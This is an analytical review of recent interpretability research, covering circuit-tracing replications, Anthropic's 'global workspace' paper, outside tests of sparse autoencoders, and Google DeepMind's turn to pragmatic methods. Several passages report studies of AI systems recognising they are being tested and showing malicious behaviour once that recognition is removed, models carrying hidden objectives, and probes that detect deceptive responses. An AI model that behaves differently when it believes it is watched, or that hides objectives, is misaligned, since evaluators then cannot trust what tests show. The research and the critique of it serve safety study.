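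The report describes two other problems. Each graph explains only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. In many graphs, too much of the influence comes from error nodes, and researchers can't trace it any further. The behaviour they traced in these small models was also often less interesting than what Anthropic had found in Haiku. None of the report's examples shows a small model planning the end of a line of verse.

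Experiments on GPT-2 helped others choose a design. Cross-layer transcoders did only modestly better than single-layer ones with the same number of weights, so groups that can't afford them give up little by using single-layer ones. Adding a linear path around the features reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2 but generally produced worse graphs. On Llama 3.2 1B, it gave a small net benefit. Google DeepMind later included such a path in some of its Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

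The replications also contradicted some of Anthropic's practical advice. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders performed significantly worse unless they shuffled the training activations across texts. To shuffle a billion tokens fully, one must first store them, and for Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation, the inputs and outputs of every MLP come to:

1 billion tokens × 16 layers × 2 × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 TB

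In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues found that training without any shuffling was less stable but ended with almost the same performance. At $20 per terabyte, skipping the shuffle would save a group about $2,600 a month in storage.

### Additions to Neuronpedia in 2026

The most important addition to circuit tracing is a way to study attention, which the original method left unexplained. Anthropic had proposed an extension by August 2025, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. In 2026 Neuronpedia launched a version from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, that generates graphs with LORSA and QK tracing. LORSA replaces attention layers with sparse, more readable components, and QK tracing is meant to show why a token drew on an earlier one. Anthropic's original graphs leave out this step in the Aunt Sally example. Circuit-tracer also gained support for transcoders trained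 at Meta.

Neuronpedia's contributors have become a mixed group. Its front page lists Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases, work from Anthropic's fellows and the Fudan team, and an OpenAI viewer for a model trained with most of its weights at zero, which makes its circuits easier to read. The site also has SAEs for Gemma 4. Individual researchers have contributed software for replicating papers and for finding recurring patterns in attribution graphs. On Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-12b* page, users can browse features and examine attention heads with a tool called HeadVis.

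The same page marks natural language autoencoders as new. The name suggests a tool that compresses an activation into a description in words. Such descriptions would be easier to read than unlabelled features, but they need the same kind of test, because a fluent sentence can be wrong about what the model is doing. People can try the tool on Neuronpedia, but its availability there doesn't show that its descriptions are accurate.

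### The "global workspace" paper

In July 2026 Anthropic used a different method to make a larger claim about Claude. Gurnee and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, while most of its processing runs automatically. The idea comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates it by contrasting planning a shopping trip with adjusting one's posture without noticing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

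They found these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activation h would change the activation at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged the answer over a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the table the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. If a small push in some direction raises the score for "Spanish" by 4 in a text about languages, by 2 in a travel guide and by 0 in a recipe, the average effect is 2. Averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally likely to output and to exclude effects that occur in only one context.

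In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, the model said the language was French and gave the franc, instead of the peseta, as the currency before the euro, but it kept writing in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with harder reasoning.

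The most striking safety result is that the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was being evaluated. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. But the lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

Researchers elsewhere have reproduced some of this on open models. Anthropic reports that Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, in its introduction to the invited comments by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda leads a team at another frontier developer, so his replication does not count as work from outside AI companies. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces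 a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia shows the lens's output for several more. The survey by Barez and colleagues, most of them at universities, covers the lens and includes notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it describes.

Nobody appears to have published an outside test of the paper's whole argument, but outsiders could test part of it. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After that training, reactions such as concern about safety appeared in the workspace while the model was still reading the user's message. A university group could look for the same change in Olmo 3's checkpoints.

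The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory behind the paper, contributed without any access to the model. In their commentary, they asked whether a concept enters the workspace completely or not at all, as their theory predicts for people. After their first draft, Anthropic added an analysis in which ambiguous evidence gives way, in later layers, to a single interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache still think this property "remains to be fully demonstrated". Their questions improved the paper, but Anthropic ran the experiments and reported the results.

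### A company studying its own product

Several of Anthropic's claims concern Claude itself, and a replication on another model cannot confirm them.

| Claim about Claude | What an outsider can check | What only Anthropic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas" | Whether open models do this | Whether changing Haiku's "Texas" features changes its answer |
| Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line | Whether its lines rhyme | Whether features for the rhyme are active at the line break |
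| Graphs are useful for about a quarter of prompts | The proportion on an open model | Which prompts Anthropic tried on Haiku |
| Sonnet 4.5 can recognise a test without mentioning it | Whether it mentions the test | What happens when the representation is removed |

The blogger haleymoller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, sees this as a structural problem. Anthropic's research post on emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5 has a button at the top inviting readers to try Claude. haleymoller argues that bias enters through emphasis and framing, because the people with the best access to a model also have the strongest reason to show that someone can understand and control it. The post does not accuse the company of inventing results. But a paper about a mechanism inside Claude is then also an argument for trusting the company that found it. Outsiders avoid questions that need access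 they do not have.

Anthropic can reply that it publishes its methods, states their limits and helps others test them. On methods, this is a strong reply. Anthropic disclosed that the graphs fail on most prompts, and its researchers co-wrote the report on shattered number representations. The company also publishes findings unfavourable to its product, such as the malicious behaviour that appeared when Sonnet 4.5 no longer recognised a test.

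haleymoller has an answer to that last point. Evidence of hidden dangers also benefits the company, because it makes people who can look inside the model seem indispensable. There is something to this, but if good news and bad news about Claude both count as self-promotion, the argument cannot help a reader decide which results to believe. The more useful part of the essay is its advice to ask of each result what kind of access made it possible and what remains unresolved.

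The findings about Claude are weakest where Anthropic alone chose what to examine. It picked the prompts, labelled the features and decided which graphs were satisfying. Replications on Gemma and GPT-2 make it more likely that the method finds real mechanisms, but they can't show how typical of Haiku the published examples are. Anthropic could address this without releasing weights by letting outsiders choose a few hundred prompts and publishing every resulting graph, including the failures.

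## Outside tests of sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's change of course

Outsiders can check only part of what Anthropic reports about Claude, but they can check far more about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because anyone can download Google's SAEs and the model they were trained on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published large SAE projects by the summer of 2024. Over the following year, several groups compared SAEs with simpler tools, and the simpler tools usually did better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was scaling back its SAE research. University researchers ran some of these tests on their own, but Google DeepMind staff co-wrote the papers on others, which makes it harder to tell how much outsiders influenced the company's decision.

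### SAEs for a model that has learned nothing

A common way to judge an SAE is to score the explanations that a language model writes for its features by how well they predict where each feature is active in other text. A high average score seems to show that the SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. All four authors were at the University of Bristol. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, each in five versions:

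- the trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the table it came from
- the same, but keeping the trained tables that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens
- Pythia's own checkpoint from before training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token

For every version, they trained Top-k SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 features active at a time, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each sampled feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation, whether those were the tokens that activated the feature.

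On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, but the difference shrank as model size increased. The result on the smallest model fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

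A random network can produce readable features because it passes on some of the structure of its input. Each token starts as its own vector, so a direction for the word "bridge" exists before any training, and "active on the word bridge" is an easy explanation to write and to confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depended on particular tokens by calculating its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

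Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total strength that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it generally stayed lower and did not rise this way.

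So SAEs for trained models do find something that random models lack, but the usual score doesn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from training. They recommend that researchers routinely compare results with a random model.

### Steering with a feature or with a prompt

A readable feature would be more useful if researchers could use it to control the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), with seven of its eight authors at Stanford, tested this on Gemma 2 using features from Gemma Scope. The researchers gave the model an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and tried to make it include a particular concept, such as baseball, in its answer. In the SAE method, they raised the strength of the feature labelled with that concept. In the prompting method, they had another language model write a prompt telling Gemma to include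 it.

GPT-4o then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent poem that only touches on baseball might get 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings, which gives 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer rated 0 on any of the three scores 0 overall, so a model gains nothing by repeating "baseball" fifty times.

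Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAE steering 0.165. Because the lowest score above zero is 1, at most about one in six SAE-steered answers scored above zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. One of their baselines, difference in means, takes a few lines of code:

d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

A researcher scores a new passage by multiplying its activations by d, the difference in means. This method reached an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.695 for the SAE feature with the matching label. AUROC is the probability that a passage containing the concept scores higher than one that doesn't, so the SAE feature ranked about 30% of such pairs wrongly and the difference in means about 6%.

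The labels explain much of this gap. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.917, and they list the quality of the labels as a caveat. But a researcher who has labelled examples can calculate the difference in means without an SAE.

### A reply that relabelled the features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They counted a feature as detecting a tag if it was active on enough of a post's tokens, and they scored every pairing of feature and tag.

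Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are tagged "baseball", and a feature picks out 60 of them and five others. The standard F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct matches, FP wrong ones and FN tagged posts that the feature missed. Here it is 120 / (120 + 5 + 40) = 0.73. Jørgensen and Hansen's version gives each wrong match about ten times the weight in this case, which lowers the score to 0.57. Their version favours features that respond to little besides their topic. They kept only the 50 best pairs and chose a steering strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features.

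On several forums, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a small trained adapter that AxBench had used as a reference. Prompting still scored higher overall, but SAE steering nearly matched it on how well the answers included the concept. The method also worked on layer 17 of Gemma 2 9B, which Jørgensen and Hansen had held out of their tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen also reran the test on 100 random features with their published labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. So AxBench was right about the features as labeled on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen showed only that the best-matched features do what their new labels predict. There may be no good feature for a particular concept, and Jørgensen and Hansen's method requires thousands of tagged texts, when much of the appeal of SAEs was that they needed no labels. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model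 and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

### A shared set of tests

*SAEBench* (2025) collected many such tests so that researchers could compare SAE designs by the same measures. Karvonen and Rager led the project, trained its SAEs and carried out most of the evaluations, and Lin built a browser for the results on Neuronpedia.

| Measure | What it tests |
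|---|---|
| Core metrics | Whether the SAE reconstructs activations accurately with few features |
| Automated interpretability | Whether explanations predict where features are active |
| Sparse probing | Whether a handful of features can detect a concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a specific feature replaces a general one |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes chosen knowledge and spares the rest |
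| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a classifier from using a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing features for one concept leaves others alone |
| RAVEL | Whether one fact about a thing can change without changing its other facts |

The first two rows are close to the measures Heap and colleagues found inadequate, since a random model can do well on them. The other six test whether the features are the right ones or are useful for something. An SAE that beats another on reconstruction may score worse on these six.

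This is not an outside test, because Conmy, McDougall and Nanda of Google DeepMind are among the authors, alongside independent researchers and the maintainers of SAELens. Researchers have since begun to question the benchmarks too, in papers such as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results they did not consider suitable for a formal paper. They had invested heavily in SAEs and reasoned that if the method would one day help with hard problems, it should already let them do something new. They chose the task of recognising when a user intends harm, which matters to any company with a chatbot.

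The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To make them harder to tell apart, the researchers added jailbreaks (text written to get around a model's refusals) to harmful requests and turned harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking how many words the request contained. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training. Doing well on this set requires recognising harmful intent in general rather than patterns specific to the training data.

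Smith and colleagues compared linear probes trained on the layer 20 activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts has less room to learn accidental patterns. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training prompts well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, while the ordinary probe was almost perfect on both. Probes with one feature did worse still, although the best of them, which used SAEs trained further on chats, came close in some cases.

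They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, to see whether the SAE had thrown away something the probe needed.

| What the linear probe reads | AUROC, familiar kinds of prompt | AUROC, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Gemma Scope's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction after further training on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

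An AUROC of 0.999 means ranking about one pair of prompts in 1,000 wrongly, and 0.951 means about one in 20, so the loss is larger than it looks. It was negligible on familiar prompts, so a test without new jailbreaks would have missed it.

SAEs did help the researchers clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the probes, and they acknowledge that the correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same cue.

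They also found that average interpretability scores can mislead because a simple average counts rarely active features as much as frequently active ones. For example, if an SAE had 990 features that scored 0.9 and were each active on one token in 1,000, and ten features that scored 0.1 and were each active on half of all tokens, the simple average would be 0.89. Weighted by how often each feature is active, the average would be 0.23, which better describes what a reader would see when looking up the features active on an ordinary sentence.

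### What changed the team's mind

Smith and colleagues called their probing result "disheartening but not enough to pivot" and said that similar findings elsewhere, on probing, unlearning and steering, had also influenced them. The probing work was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), which found that simple baselines matched SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described the group's results as "substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier. The unlearning work was a 2024 paper by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, and the steering result was AxBench.

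| Result that the team cited | Use of SAEs | Authors from Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Steering | None |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing in difficult conditions | Rajamanoharan, Nanda |
| Farrell, Lau and Conmy | Unlearning | Conmy |

The team described this as external work, but only AxBench had no author from Google DeepMind. Kantamneni and Engels did their study in Nanda's group at MATS, so their supervisor also helped decide what the company's team would work on.

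A member of the team gave a fuller list of reasons in an exchange with Marks, a researcher at Anthropic. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had known faults such as absorption and missing features, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. The team member named only probing and unlearning as failed tasks, plus an "etc" that may have included steering. The random-transformer test is not among the reasons in either place.

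The team said that published work by others contributed to its decision, but there is no evidence that outsiders working alone caused it. I think the team was most likely persuaded mainly by its own experiments and those of its students, and AxBench made it harder to dismiss those results as bad luck with one task.

### The objection from Anthropic

Marks, who had helped to supervise SAEBench, thought the probing result was valuable but the team had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought that if simple methods without interpretation are good enough, people should lower their hopes for interpretability in general,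 not only for SAEs.

He would rather test cases where nobody has the data to train a probe. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and uses gender as a cue. Marks and his co-authors had removed the cue by finding the gender features and switching them off, without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that the task was easier than he had thought, because a cruder method, deleting gendered words, had since done well on it.

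The Google DeepMind researcher replied that if probes can detect harmful intent and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. In the researcher's view, SAE probes that came close would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept. Another commenter pointed out that a reconstruction can only lose information, so an SAE probe starts at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues had listed several possible causes, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts and that the SAE may have missed the relevant directions. Better SAEs would fix only the second problem, and the experiment could not separate the two.

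### From complete explanations to useful ones

In the March announcement, Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and they praised Matryoshka training as a real improvement. They also recommended the further training on chats, and Google DeepMind later used both techniques in Gemma Scope 2.

In December 2025 the team described a broader turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. Barez and colleagues contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Pragmatic researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety problem, and use whatever method does best on it. The harmful-requests experiment already worked this way. In March the team had said it would next compare models before and after a change in training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that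 reason at length.

Proxy tasks suit outside researchers partly because some of the methods need little computing power. A linear probe for Gemma 2 9B has about 3,600 weights, one for each number in the activation, while an SAE with 131,072 features has about 940 million. A student can train the probe on a few thousand labelled prompts in minutes. But the approach depends on the proxy task resembling the real one, which Barez and colleagues list among the open problems. A probe that recognises harmful requests, for example, may be little help in finding out whether a model has harmful plans of its own.

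### The claim that companies have retreated

Some people see Google DeepMind's decision as part of a wider withdrawal from interpretability research. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that new laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that tests of its outputs cannot supply this evidence. They argue that interpretability is needed to provide it but is not yet mature enough, and that the largest frontier developers other than Anthropic are pulling back from interpretability.

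Seth and Sankarapu's evidence for this retreat is thin. All the company research they cite for it concerns Google DeepMind, and their account of the shift does not cover OpenAI or Meta. The rest of the evidence is institutional, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute and the international summits changing their emphasis from safety to impact. Those changes do not show what researchers inside companies do, though they may matter for regulation. Seth and Sankarapu describe their claim as qualitative, not a proven trend.

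Whether Google DeepMind retreated from interpretability also depends on what counts as interpretability. Under one proposal, developers would give outside evaluators evidence from linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of models before and after training. Google DeepMind had endorsed linear probes in March 2025 and named such comparisons as a priority. If those methods count, the company changed tools and kept working on the subject. Its change looks like a retreat only if the aim is to reverse-engineer models completely.

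Seth and Sankarapu make a stronger case about access. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a probe still needs careful use, since among 1,000 honest responses and ten deceptive ones it would raise about 20 alarms, half of them false. But evaluators outside the companies cannot run one on a closed model.

### How the outside share can rise without more outside work

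If companies published less, outsiders would appear to gain ground. Suppose outsiders write 60 interpretability papers in a year and frontier developers write 40. The table shows two possibilities for the next year.

| | First year | Companies publish half as much | Outsiders publish twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside papers | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Inside papers | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| All papers | 100 | 80 | 160 |
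| Outside share | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The share depends only on the ratio of outside to inside papers, so it is the same in both cases, even though outsiders doubled their output in one, while in the other their output stayed the same and the field lost a fifth of its papers. Anyone who reports a rising share should therefore give both totals.

In practice, one company's withdrawal would have a limited effect on the overall outside share. Google DeepMind had an author on about 4.7% of the conference safety papers counted earlier. If its share of interpretability papers is similar, losing all of them would raise the outside share by at most about five points. The effect would be much larger in a narrow subject such as training SAEs, where a few company teams published a good part of the best-known work.

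Mentoring could push the share the other way. When a company researcher loses interest in SAEs, the students they supervise probably choose other subjects too. Suppose ten of the 60 outside papers had a company mentor who was not an author. If companies halved their own output and those ten projects never started, outsiders would publish 50 of 70 papers, and their share would still rise 11 points to 71%.

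### What outsiders and companies work on now

Barez and colleagues divide current research into six orientations, and the access each one needs largely determines who can pursue it.

| Orientation | Aim | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Better results on safety-related tasks | An open-weight model and labelled examples |
| Ambitious | A complete account of the mechanisms | Weights, and usually SAEs or transcoders for every layer |
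| Developmental | How models learn | Checkpoints, as in Pythia or Olmo |
| Across time | What caused a behaviour | Checkpoints and training text |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | A model capable enough to describe its own processing |
| Automated | AI systems that do the research | Paid access to strong models, and weights to study |

Outside researchers still work on SAEs, partly to repair them and partly to find out what they miss. Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelling, Ma and colleagues' tests of supposed reasoning features, and the Fudan-based team's extension of circuit tracing to attention all date from 2026.

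Anthropic has stayed closest to the ambitious aim, and Seth and Sankarapu treat it as the exception to the retreat they describe. Besides its work on a "global workspace" in Claude, they cite an experiment in which teams tried to find an objective that others had hidden in a model. Teams with interpretability tools and training data did much better than a team without either. Marks, whose group ran the experiment, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in it. An outside group could repeat that comparison on Olmo but not on Claude.
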